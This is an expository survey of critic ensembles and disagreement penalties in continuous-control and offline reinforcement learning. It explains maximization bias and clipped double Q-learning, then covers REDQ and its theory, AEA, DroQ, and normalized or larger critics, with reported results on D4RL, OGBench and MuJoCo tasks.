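# Critic ensembles and disagreement penalties in continuous control and offline reinforcement learning

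## Why policies exploit the errors of a learned critic

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes a state $s$ (such as the robot's joint angles and velocities), takes an action $a$ (such as the torques at its joints) and receives a number $r$, called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the aim as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In continuous control, where actions are vectors of real numbers rather than choices from a short list, researchers usually multiply the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This discounted sum is called the return.

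Many algorithms train a critic, a neural network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. A policy trained to maximize that estimate tends to find actions whose value the critic overestimates. One family of remedies trains an ensemble of critics on the same task, each starting from different random weights, and lowers the estimate where they disagree. Some methods apply the same idea to dynamics models, networks that predict the next state and reward. The open question is whether disagreement shows where the estimates are wrong or the penalty simply makes the policy cautious.

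### The actor and the critic

To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ and moves $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\theta'}(s', \pi(s')).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the critic's weights and $\theta'$ a slowly updated copy, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. The target contains one real reward and one estimate. Building an estimate on another estimate is called bootstrapping.

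The policy is a second network, the actor, with weights $\phi$. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, give the rule for improving it:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\nabla_a Q^\pi(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right].$$

The first factor is the direction in action space in which the value rises fastest. The second converts that direction into a change in the actor's weights. The formula requires the true value function $Q^\pi$, which is unknown, so the algorithm uses the learned $Q_\theta$ instead. The actor therefore moves toward actions with higher $Q_\theta$, whether the increase comes from reward or from error in the estimate.

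### Maximization bias

Suppose an agent has ten actions to choose from, each with a true value of 0. The critic's estimates carry independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is unbiased. The largest of the ten, however, has an expected value of about 1.54, so an agent that picks the action with the largest estimate overestimates its value by about 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

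This is called maximization bias. Q-learning, an algorithm for finite lists of actions, builds it into the target by using $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ as the value of the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that, with the same independent standard normal errors, the bias of a single update grows with the number of actions. It also cites a 1993 result of Thrun and Schwartz that if the errors are uniform on $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$ and there are $m$ actions, the target can be too high by up to $\gamma\epsilon\frac{m-1}{m+1}$. A lower bound in *ADDQ* (2025), for a simple one-decision problem, likewise grows with the variance of the rewards and the number of actions.

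An actor in continuous control has no list to take a maximum over. It only makes small gradient steps, and it is less obvious that the same thing should happen. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger prove that it does, under an assumption worth looking at. Imagine one small step of the actor up the learned critic, leading to $\pi_{\text{approx}}$, and a step of the same size up the true value function, leading to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Then, in expectation over states,

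$$Q_\theta(\pi_{\text{approx}}) \ge Q_\theta(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{true}}) \ge Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{approx}}).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each policy update is the best one for the value function whose gradient it follows. The middle inequality is an assumption that, on average, the critic does not underestimate the policy that the true gradient would have produced. If this assumption holds, the critic overestimates the policy that its own gradient produced. Every form of pessimism works by deliberately lowering the critic's estimates so that the middle inequality no longer holds.

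"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" found that the critic in DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic algorithm) clearly overestimated returns on two simulated legged robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The paper compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return that the current policy earned over 1,000 episodes.

### How one error reaches other states

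Because the target at one state contains the estimate at the next, an error does not stay where it arose. Let $\delta_t$ be the part of the target that the critic fails to fit at step $t$, the target minus the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues unroll the recursion and obtain

$$Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}(r_i - \delta_i)\right].$$

The critic learns the return minus the discounted sum of temporal-difference errors (target minus estimate) along the rest of the episode. If each estimate is 0.1 above its target and $\gamma = 0.99$, these errors add up to an overestimate of about 10 over a long episode.

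*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) gives a small example of how this affects the choice of action. The start state has two actions, left and right, which both give zero reward. Going left leads to states where rewards come from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so left is worse on average. Q-learning still goes left with high probability in the early episodes, because after a few samples at least one of the later actions usually has a positive estimated value by chance, and the target carries that estimate back to the start state.

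Underestimates spread less than overestimates because a policy avoids actions that look bad, so their values seldom enter a target. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) makes the same point about greedy action selection.

### Why offline learning has no correction

An agent that learns online can correct its critic's overestimates by acting on them. If the critic overrates an action, the actor takes it, the environment returns a lower reward than expected, and the next updates reduce the estimate. Overestimation can even help, because it leads the agent to explore parts of the environment it knows little about.

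In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset collected by another policy (the behavior policy). It never acts in the environment during training, so it cannot test the critic's estimates by trying the actions. The target still needs $Q(s', \pi(s'))$, so the critic must estimate a value even when the actor proposes an out-of-distribution action, one unlike those the dataset contains for that state. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) identifies bootstrapping from such actions as a key source of instability, with the error accumulating from one update to the next.

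Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying problem extrapolation error. To isolate it, they trained two DDPG agents side by side on Hopper for 1 million steps. One agent acted in the environment, and the other learned from the same stored transitions but had no influence on which ones were collected. The second agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable.

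Two further runs show that neither broad coverage nor expert data is enough to prevent the failure. When the offline agent trained on 1 million transitions from a policy that explored with heavy random noise, its value estimates remained unstable and its performance suffered. When it trained only on transitions from an expert, it failed to learn because it soon drifted to actions the expert never took, whose values the critic overestimated. Lack of data near an action is the most obvious cause of such errors, but not the only one. The training loss also weights errors by how often each state and action occur in the dataset, rather than how often the new policy would visit them.

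The remedy in that work keeps the actor's actions close to those in the data. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that such constraints discourage unfamiliar actions whether they are good or bad. If a critic can predict the value of an unfamiliar action with confidence, the agent should be free to take it. This argument for ensembles depends on having a usable measure of confidence.

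### Disagreement and the lower confidence bound

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and would shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. If an action gives a reward of +1 or −1 depending on a fair coin flip, no amount of data will help predict the next flip, but enough data will show that the average reward is 0. A critic estimates an average, so the concern is epistemic uncertainty.

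An ensemble is a rough gauge of that part. Training pulls all members towards similar values on the state-action pairs in the dataset. Elsewhere nothing ties them down, and their different initial weights can leave them far apart. The standard deviation of their predictions, $\sigma(s,a)$, is the disagreement or spread. Subtracting it from the mean gives a lower confidence bound,

$$Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) - \beta\,\sigma(s,a),$$

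with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. Online algorithms sometimes add the spread instead, to encourage exploration of unfamiliar actions. The weak spot is that the members share an architecture, a dataset and often their targets as well. They can all be wrong in the same direction, and then the spread is small exactly where a penalty should be large.

The ensemble methods grew out of a version with two critics, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced in 2018 as clipped double Q-learning. An earlier technique, double Q-learning, lets one estimator choose the action and another evaluate it, so that the noise behind the choice does not also inflate the value. With actors the trick worked only partly: the two critics learn from the same stored data and from each other's targets, so their errors are not independent. The clipped variant takes the smaller of the two estimates,

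$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', \pi(s')),$$

and trains both critics towards it. If the two estimates were independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum would lie $0.56\,\sigma$ below their mean, so taking the minimum amounts to a lower confidence bound with a fixed, mild penalty. The authors accept that this may underestimate, on the ground that the actor does not chase low values. On Hopper and Walker2d it greatly reduced the overestimation they had measured in DDPG. More critics make the minimum lower still, and SAC-N takes this up with ensembles of up to 500.

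### D4RL and its successors

Most offline results come from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that provides fixed datasets, typically of about 1 million steps, and the simulators for testing the finished policy. Papers on ensembles repeatedly use three of its domains.

| Domain | Task | Datasets | Meaning of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | Make a simulated robot run or hop (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d) | random, medium, medium-replay, medium-expert | Return of an agent trained online with soft actor-critic |
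| AntMaze | Steer a four-legged robot to a goal in a maze, with a reward only at the goal | three maze sizes, with "play" and "diverse" variants | Estimate of the maximum possible score |
| Adroit | Use a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball | human, cloned, expert | Return of a policy that first copied human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning |

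MuJoCo is the physics simulator behind these tasks, and soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard online algorithm. A "medium" dataset holds 1 million steps from a partly trained agent. "Medium-replay" holds all the steps an agent stored while training to that level, only about 100,000 to 200,000 depending on the robot, and "medium-expert" mixes in expert data. AntMaze tests stitching, in which the policy has to join pieces of routes from the dataset. Adroit's human data contain 25 demonstrations per task.

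To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale returns:

$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 represents the performance of a policy that acts at random. As the table shows, a score of 100 represents a different standard in each domain, and scores in Gym-MuJoCo can exceed it. An average across domains therefore has no clear meaning.

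Newer benchmarks have taken over part of D4RL's role. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built the main one, *OGBench*, for agents that must reach any goal on request. It has 85 datasets and scores policies by success rate. Its longest maze task takes about 3,000 steps, against roughly 400 for AntMaze in D4RL. Researchers in ordinary offline learning use its single-task variants, which fix one goal and relabel the data with a reward for reaching it (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, 2026).

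*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) calls the standard D4RL tasks saturated as of 2024 and tests mainly on OGBench. OGBench still leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026), Sochopoulos, Whitammer and colleagues compare ten methods offline, and none succeeds more than 8 percent of the time on the tasks with three cubes. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes D4RL as the standard suite for offline continuous control, and *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks. Results on D4RL alone are probably no longer convincing evidence for a new method, but it remains the benchmark to consult for critic ensembles because most of their published scores are on it.

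### Three things to measure

A benchmark score records what a policy earned and is silent on why. Three comparisons get closer to the reason.

**Disagreement against actual error.** In a simulator, one can set the robot to state $s$, apply action $a$, follow the policy to the end, and average the return over many runs. The actual error is the distance between that average and the ensemble's mean, and one can check whether it is large where the critics' spread is large. This is a stricter test than showing that the spread rises on unfamiliar inputs. An and colleagues found that ten critics disagreed more on uniformly random actions than on the behavior policy's actions, but they didn't compare the spread with true returns, so their result leaves open whether spread follows error. Random actions are also an easy case, unlike the dangerous actions, which an actor picks because their estimates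 are high.

Estimation bias is the critic's estimate minus the policy's measured return, and the DDPG experiments on Hopper and Walker2d measured it. A positive bias means the penalty was too weak to stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors. A large negative bias means the critic is conservative but inaccurate. This need not hurt the policy, because the actor uses only the gradient of the value with respect to the action, and subtracting the same constant from every action's value leaves that gradient unchanged. Bias that varies between actions does harm the policy, and averaging the bias over states can hide this variation.

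One test is to compare the policy's return with that of a policy that stays near the data. The simplest such policy is behavior cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the dataset's actions and uses no critic. If cloning scores as well as a policy trained with a pessimistic critic, that policy's score is not evidence that the critic's uncertainty estimates were good.

Behavior cloning can be hard to beat. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated many D4RL tasks and added new locomotion datasets in *Minari*. They call D4RL "still the default offline RL benchmark" but note that it depends on unmaintained software. On the new Hopper data, cloning averages 95.4, and the five other entries, none of them a large critic ensemble, fall between 94.5 and 96.1. Trained agents produced those datasets, which favors copying, and the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run,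 which raises them for every entry. The scores are also not on D4RL's scale, because the reference experts are stronger. The methods differ far more on AntMaze, where cloning averages 47.0 and AWAC, which gives more weight to actions that its critic rates highly, reaches 72.8. CQL, which is pessimistic but doesn't use disagreement, lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data and scores 31.9, worse than cloning.

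## REDQ and the minimum over a random pair of critics

An online agent can learn more from each environment step if it updates its critic several times before taking the next one. The number of critic updates per environment step is called the update-to-data ratio, or replay ratio. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) notes that DQN (deep Q-network), an early neural version of Q-learning, uses a ratio of 0.25, or one update every four steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a ratio of 1. Much higher ratios are risky because a critic that trains repeatedly on the same transitions also bootstraps repeatedly from its own errors, with little new experience to correct them.

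Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced REDQ, an algorithm that can run 20 updates per environment step, in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*. REDQ keeps the minimum over two critics from clipped double Q-learning but draws the two at random from an ensemble of ten. The main baseline, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), already used 20 to 40 updates per step, but it trained partly on transitions from a learned dynamics model, while REDQ uses only real transitions.

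### The algorithm line by line

REDQ's three main settings are the number of critics $N=10$, the number of critics in each minimum $M=2$, and the number of updates per environment step $G=20$.

1. Create a policy and ten critics with independent random weights, plus a slowly updated copy of each critic for computing targets. Take 5,000 random actions and store the transitions before any training starts.
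2. Take one action with the current policy and store the transition $(s,a,r,s')$.
3. Draw a batch of 256 stored transitions, and draw a set $\mathcal{M}$ of two different critics from the ten.
4. For each transition, sample a next action $a'$ from the current policy and compute a single target:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i\in\mathcal{M}} Q_{\theta'_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right).$$

5. Move all ten critics towards this same target by one gradient step, then move each slow copy 0.5 percent of the way towards its critic.
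6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 20 updates. Then update the actor once, in the direction that increases

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s), \qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot|s),$$

and return to step 2.

The term with $\alpha$ is SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied actions and is unrelated to critic disagreement. For each environment step, REDQ updates each of its ten critics 20 times (200 critic updates in total) but updates the actor only once. Chen and colleagues limited the actor to one update so that any gain over SAC would come mainly from the extra critic training.

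REDQ uses the minimum only in the target. The actor compares actions in the same state by their mean value across the critics, so disagreement about an action carries no direct penalty. It affects the actor indirectly, through the target. If the critics disagree about the value of the policy's action in $s'$, the target for the action that leads to $s'$ is lower, and all ten critics are trained toward that lower value. The penalty therefore discourages actions that lead, one or more steps later, to states where the critics disagree about what the policy will do.

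SAC is stricter because it uses the minimum for both the target and the actor, as *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

REDQ needed far fewer environment steps than SAC with one update per step. On the simulated robot Hopper, REDQ reached a return of 3,500 after 116,000 steps, while SAC took 933,000. To reach a return of 5,000, REDQ took 153,000 steps on the four-legged Ant and 255,000 on Humanoid, while SAC took 771,000 and 945,000. Averaged over four robots, REDQ's return was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end, although MBPO finished ahead on Ant. MBPO took about 75 percent longer to run. These figures are averages over five runs per method.

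### What M and N control

The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

$$\min(Q_i,Q_j) = \frac{Q_i+Q_j}{2} - \frac{|Q_i-Q_j|}{2}.$$

Averaging the minimum over every pair of critics in the ensemble gives $\bar{Q} - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the mean absolute difference between two critics. REDQ's target is therefore, on average, a lower confidence bound with a fixed coefficient. For independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $0.56\,\sigma$, the same as in clipped double Q-learning, so drawing a random pair from ten critics makes the target no more pessimistic than using only two critics.

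Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues makes a similar point for a finite list of actions, where the target takes a maximum over the next action. They write each critic's estimate as the true value plus an error, $Q^i(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + e^i_{sa}$, and assume that the errors are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution for every critic. The bias that one update introduces is then

$$Z_{M,N} = \gamma\left(\max_{a'} Q_{\mathcal{M}}(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q^\pi(s',a')\right).$$

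Here $Q_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the smallest of the $M$ estimates in the random subset. The theorem has four parts:

- The expected bias $\mathbb{E}[Z_{M,N}]$ does not depend on $N$.
- With $M=1$ it is never negative, which is the familiar maximization bias.
- It never rises as $M$ grows.
- If the errors have an upper bound, some $M$ is large enough to make it negative.

The first part follows because any two subsets of $M$ critics have the same distribution, so the size of the full ensemble does not matter. The third holds because adding a critic to a minimum cannot raise it.

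For errors spread uniformly over $[-\tau,\tau]$ there is an exact formula. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, derived it for their own algorithm, which takes the minimum over the whole ensemble. With $m$ actions of equal true value and $M$ critics in the minimum, the expected bias is

$$\gamma\tau\left(1 - 2\prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{k+1/M}\right).$$

For ten actions, the formula gives these values:

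| Critics in the minimum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bias, in units of $\gamma\tau$ | +0.82 | +0.46 | +0.19 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum over its whole ensemble, so adding critics to steady the estimate also lowers it. REDQ takes the minimum over a random subset of $M$ of its $N$ critics, so $M$ sets the bias and $N$ can be increased to steady the estimate.

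Zero may not be the right bias to aim for online. Lan and colleagues built a small problem in which one of two initial actions leads to eight further actions with noisy rewards. When those rewards were positive on average, ordinary Q-learning's overestimates led it to explore the noisy region, so it found the best policy fastest, while double Q-learning settled on the worse action. When the rewards were negative on average, double Q-learning was fastest.

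Theorem 2 bounds the variance of the target when the algorithm averages it over all possible subsets of size $M$ instead of drawing one. If $v_M$ is the variance of $\max_{a'}\min_{j\in B}Q^j(s',a')$ for a single subset $B$, then the variance of the averaged target is at most about $M^2v_M/N$ for large $N$, and it vanishes as $N$ grows. The proof relies on counting the pairings of subsets that share a critic. Two subsets with no critic in common have independent minima, and most pairings in a large ensemble are of this kind. With $M=2$, about 38 percent of pairings share a critic when $N=10$ and 4 percent when $N=100$.

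In practice, REDQ draws one random pair of critics per update instead of computing this average. If the critics' errors are independent, the variance of that single target does not depend on the ensemble size $N$. This is Werge and colleagues' main theoretical criticism of REDQ, though they acknowledge that repeated draws use every critic over many updates. A larger $N$ does reduce the variance of the mean used to update the actor.

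Chen and colleagues also tested the averaged target, which they call "Weighted". It did worse than the random pair on Ant and Hopper, about the same on Humanoid and slightly better on Walker2d. REDQ's performance evidently doesn't come from lower variance in the target. They suggest that the randomness may limit overfitting early on or help exploration.

REDQ's critics share their batches and targets, so it is hard to defend the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that each error is the sum of a part common to all critics and an independent part, which gives any two errors a correlation of $\rho$. The penalty from taking the minimum over a pair depends only on the independent part, so for normal errors it shrinks from $0.56\,\sigma$ to $0.56\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or $0.18\,\sigma$ at $\rho=0.9$.

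When the critics share some of their error, a larger $M$ still cannot raise the target, and the expected bias is still independent of $N$ as long as the critics are interchangeable. But the variance no longer vanishes as $N$ grows, because averaging does not remove the shared error. If the errors are entirely shared, the minimum equals any single critic's estimate, so no choice of $M$ removes the overestimation.

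The zero-mean assumption fails as soon as training begins. Theorem 1 describes a single update, and any bias in that update's target becomes part of every critic's estimate, so the errors no longer average zero at the next update. The theorem gives the direction in which bias starts to build up, but the level at which it settles has to be measured.

### The bias on the policy's own states

Chen and colleagues measured it as follows. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy from random starting states. For each state and action it visited, they took the mean of the ten critics as the estimate and the discounted return over the rest of the episode as the true value. They divided the difference by the absolute average return, which makes early and late stages of training comparable:

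$$\text{normalized bias} = \frac{\bar{Q}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)}{|\bar{G}|}.$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average discounted return over the state-action pairs that the policy visits. They then computed the mean and standard deviation of the normalized bias over those pairs. The mean shows whether the critics generally overestimate or underestimate, and the standard deviation shows how much the bias varies across pairs.

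They compared REDQ with two simpler algorithms, also at 20 updates per step. SAC-20 is SAC with the higher ratio, so it has a minimum but no large ensemble. The other, AVG, has the ensemble but no minimum, and its target uses the average of all the critics. On Ant, the three behaved quite differently:

| Algorithm | Mean normalized bias | Standard deviation of the bias | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
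| REDQ | Small, negative and nearly constant for most of training | Very low for most of training | Fastest |
| AVG | Slightly closer to zero than REDQ's | Lower than SAC-20's, higher than REDQ's | Between the two |
| SAC-20 | Fluctuates, and varies widely between runs | High | Poor |

AVG's mean bias was closer to zero than REDQ's, but its policy performed worse. The same was true of SAC-20 on Humanoid, where its mean bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's. Chen and colleagues conclude that how even the bias is matters as much as its average.

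Errors that differ between actions can make the agent pick the wrong one, even when the critic's mean bias is zero. Suppose the true values of two actions are 10 and 9. If the critic underestimates both by 3, it rates them 7 and 6, and the agent still picks the better one. If it underestimates the first by 1 and overestimates the second by 1, it rates them 9 and 10, and the agent picks the worse one.

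This is real evidence that REDQ's estimates are good for the state-action pairs its policy visits, and few papers on ensembles offer as much. But the standard deviation of the bias is measured only over those pairs, which include roughly one action per state, whereas the choice of action depends on how the bias varies between actions in the same state. A critic could have an even bias over the visited pairs and still be badly wrong about other actions. In online training, the agent would probably discover these errors by trying those actions. The experiment also doesn't compare the critics' disagreement with their error at each point, so it shows that the ensemble as a whole is accurate, but not that its disagreement can be used to distinguish good estimates from bad ones.

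### Changing N, M and the rule

The ablations on Ant fit the theory fairly well. With $M$ fixed at 2, Chen and colleagues tried ensembles of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 critics. Larger ensembles generally had a more stable mean bias, a lower standard deviation and better returns, and five critics already gave much of the benefit.

The REDQ experiments also used fractional values to vary $M$ more finely. For example, $M=1.5$ means that each update uses one or two critics with equal probability. The mean bias fell as $M$ rose, as Theorem 1 predicts, and $M=2$ performed best overall. With larger values, the estimates became so low that the agent struggled to learn.

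How the pair is chosen matters much less. Dividing the ten critics into five fixed pairs and drawing one pair worked as well as drawing any two critics. Random ensemble mixture, which replaces the minimum with a randomly weighted average of the critics, behaved like AVG and had a positive bias.

Taking the minimum over every critic, as Maxmin Q-learning does, failed most clearly. With more than three critics, the bias turned strongly negative and built up quickly, the critics became unstable, and performance was poor. The size of the penalty partly explains this. The expected minimum of ten independent normal estimates lies $1.54\,\sigma$ below their mean, almost three times as far as the minimum of two. Penalties also build up from one target to the next, as overestimates do.

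Lan and colleagues had successfully used minima over as many as nine critics, but in games with a small set of actions. The target in those games takes a maximum over actions, which pushes the estimate up while the minimum over critics pushes it down. In the table above for ten actions, the two effects balance at four critics. REDQ's target in continuous control uses an action sampled from the policy instead of a maximum over actions, so it has much less upward bias to offset a minimum over many critics.

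Werge and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on 14 tasks, with ten critics and 20 updates per step. The table gives final returns on eight of them after 300,000 environment steps, averaged over ten runs with the extremes left out. The last three tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns run from 0 to 1,000. AEA, their own method, learns the size of the penalty.

| Task | Minimum over all ten | REDQ | AEA |
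|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 4,828 | 4,744 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,425 | 8,678 | 9,661 |
| Hopper | 2,063 | 3,415 | 3,555 |
| Walker2d | 1,035 | 4,749 | 4,652 |
| Humanoid | 5,341 | 5,404 | 5,376 |
| Hopper-stand | 0 | 109 | 935 |
| Humanoid-walk | 2 | 454 | 484 |
| Quadruped-walk | 112 | 932 | 947 |

When the target uses the minimum over all critics, the agent learns almost nothing on several tasks, which confirms the collapse. On MuJoCo's Humanoid task, however, its return is within 2 percent of REDQ's. The collapse therefore doesn't happen on every continuous control task, and it is even less general offline, where SAC-N succeeds with a minimum over far larger ensembles.

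### Learning the size of the penalty

REDQ's coefficient of one half on the mean pairwise difference $\delta$ is the same on every task and at every stage of training. Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation (AEA), the method of Werge and colleagues, replaces it with two numbers that change during training. One sets the estimate in the target and the other the estimate that the actor maximizes:

$$Q_{\text{target}} = \bar{Q}_{\theta'} + \bar{\kappa}\,\delta_{\theta'}, \qquad Q_{\text{actor}} = \bar{Q}_{\theta} + \kappa\,\delta_{\theta}.$$

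A negative coefficient is pessimistic and a positive one optimistic. REDQ corresponds, on average, to $\bar{\kappa}=-\tfrac12$ and $\kappa=0$.

After each environment step, AEA checks whether the actor's estimate $Q_{\text{actor}}(s,a)$ lies mostly above or mostly below the target on a batch of stored transitions. If it lies mostly above, the algorithm raises $\bar{\kappa}$ and lowers $\kappa$, which brings the estimate and the target closer together. If it lies mostly below, the algorithm does the reverse. The update uses only the direction of the gap, so a few huge errors cannot cause a huge change. In the experiments, $\bar{\kappa}$ became negative while $\kappa$ usually stayed near zero or rose above it. These results suggest that REDQ's combination of a cautious target and a neutral actor is a sensible default.

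Werge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, $\bar{\kappa}$ settles at the value that cancels the average bias of the ensemble mean. There are reasons to be careful with this result:

- The update compares one estimate with another and never looks at a measured return. The link to true values rests on assumptions about the errors, among them that they are independent across critics. The paper concedes that a shared store of transitions violates this.
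- The proof also needs $|\bar{\kappa}|$ to stay below a limit. For ten critics and $\gamma=0.99$ that limit works out at about 0.009, and REDQ's coefficient of 0.5 is more than 50 times as large. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, since the version of REDQ for finite lists of states and actions converges anyway, but it means that the guarantee covers very little pessimism.
- A single coefficient for all states can only correct an average. If the critics overestimate half of the state-action pairs by 2, get the other half right and disagree equally on both, the best $\bar{\kappa}$ leaves errors of +1 and −1.

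AEA gets higher returns than REDQ on ten of the 14 tasks. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The large exception is Hopper-stand, where AEA scores 935 and REDQ scores 109. Tuning the penalty during training seems to help on some tasks and do little harm on the others.

### Two critics with dropout

REDQ's main practical drawback is the computation its ten critics require. In *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2021) asked whether ten critics were necessary. They interpreted the random pair as a sample from a distribution over plausible critics and looked for a way to sample with less computation. They used dropout, which turns one network into many slightly different ones by switching off a random selection of its hidden units at each pass.

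DroQ has just two critics, each with dropout and layer normalization (which rescales the activations within a layer to a standard mean and variance). The target takes the minimum of the two, and everything else follows REDQ, including the 20 updates per environment step. DroQ's returns closely matched REDQ's on Walker2d and Ant, were higher on Hopper and were slightly lower on Humanoid. Its estimation bias was about as close to zero as REDQ's. On Hopper, one environment step with its 20 updates took 948 milliseconds, compared with 2,328 for REDQ. DroQ's critics had about 142,000 parameters against REDQ's 699,000, and its peak memory use was 73 megabytes against 241.

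Shrinking REDQ's ensemble does not achieve this. With three critics, REDQ ran about as fast as DroQ but earned lower returns on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and even with five it was somewhat worse on all four robots. Returns also fell when Hiraoka and colleagues replaced DroQ's two critics with a single dropout network and took the minimum over two random passes through it. Dropout and layer normalization depended on each other, since removing either one lowered returns and worsened the bias on Ant and Humanoid.

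DroQ needs layer normalization, which adds no randomness and provides no measure of disagreement between critics. At least part of the benefit of a large ensemble at a high update ratio must therefore come from more stable training rather than from uncertainty estimates.

### Normalized and larger critics

Later work mostly sought the same stability without the ensemble. One line began with batch normalization, which rescales each hidden feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. It had worked poorly in critics, and Hiraoka and colleagues found no benefit from it at 20 updates per step. Bhatt, Argus and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in *CrossNorm* (2019). A critic processes stored actions for $Q(s,a)$ and the current policy's actions for the target, and the two have different statistics, so normalizing them separately shifts the estimate and its target by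 different amounts.

They solved this by computing the statistics over both kinds together. With this change, DDPG trained stably on four MuJoCo tasks without the slowly updated copies of its networks, whereas ordinary DDPG learned nothing without them. The later algorithm CrossQ builds on the same idea. It drops the copies and passes current and next state-action pairs through the critic in a single batch, as *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) explains.

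CrossQ was designed to avoid the computation that high update ratios require, but later versions have raised the ratio again. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found CrossQ difficult to tune on the DeepMind Control Suite and stabilized it by normalizing the network's weights as well. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that this version at five updates per step is competitive with BRO at ten.

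A second line of work makes the critic larger. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (BRO), Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) found that larger critics can help if they are strongly regularized, and paired them with exploration that favors uncertain actions. They report better results than the leading model-based and model-free methods across 40 tasks, including near-optimal policies for the difficult Dog and Humanoid robots. *SimBa* (2024) changed only the network architecture. With this architecture, SAC kept improving on three humanoid tasks as the networks grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters.

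At high update ratios, agents also overfit to their earliest experience and then learn poorly from what follows. Pessimism does not address this problem, which the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists as primacy bias. One remedy is to reset the networks periodically while keeping the stored data. Another is to normalize the critic's output features, which has allowed SAC to run at up to 32 updates per step, more than REDQ's 20.

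Methods with high update ratios therefore now usually use a few well-normalized critics, often large ones, and sometimes resets. *R2R2* (2026) describes the same progression from randomized ensembles to batch normalization and then to BRO and SimBa. It names SimbaV2, a larger and more carefully normalized successor to SimBa, as the state of the art. The minimum over two critics has outlasted the large ensemble, and *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) still computes its target with that minimum.

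REDQ remains in use as a baseline and a component. Werge and colleagues treat it as the strongest fixed rule for combining critics and note its success on physical robots. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, apply REDQ's random minimum to teams of agents. Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, trained agents to choose a series of scientific experiments and then changed the statistics of those experiments. Algorithms with dropout or ensembles performed well after the change. This robustness is a different benefit from fast learning, and it is not obvious that normalization provides it.

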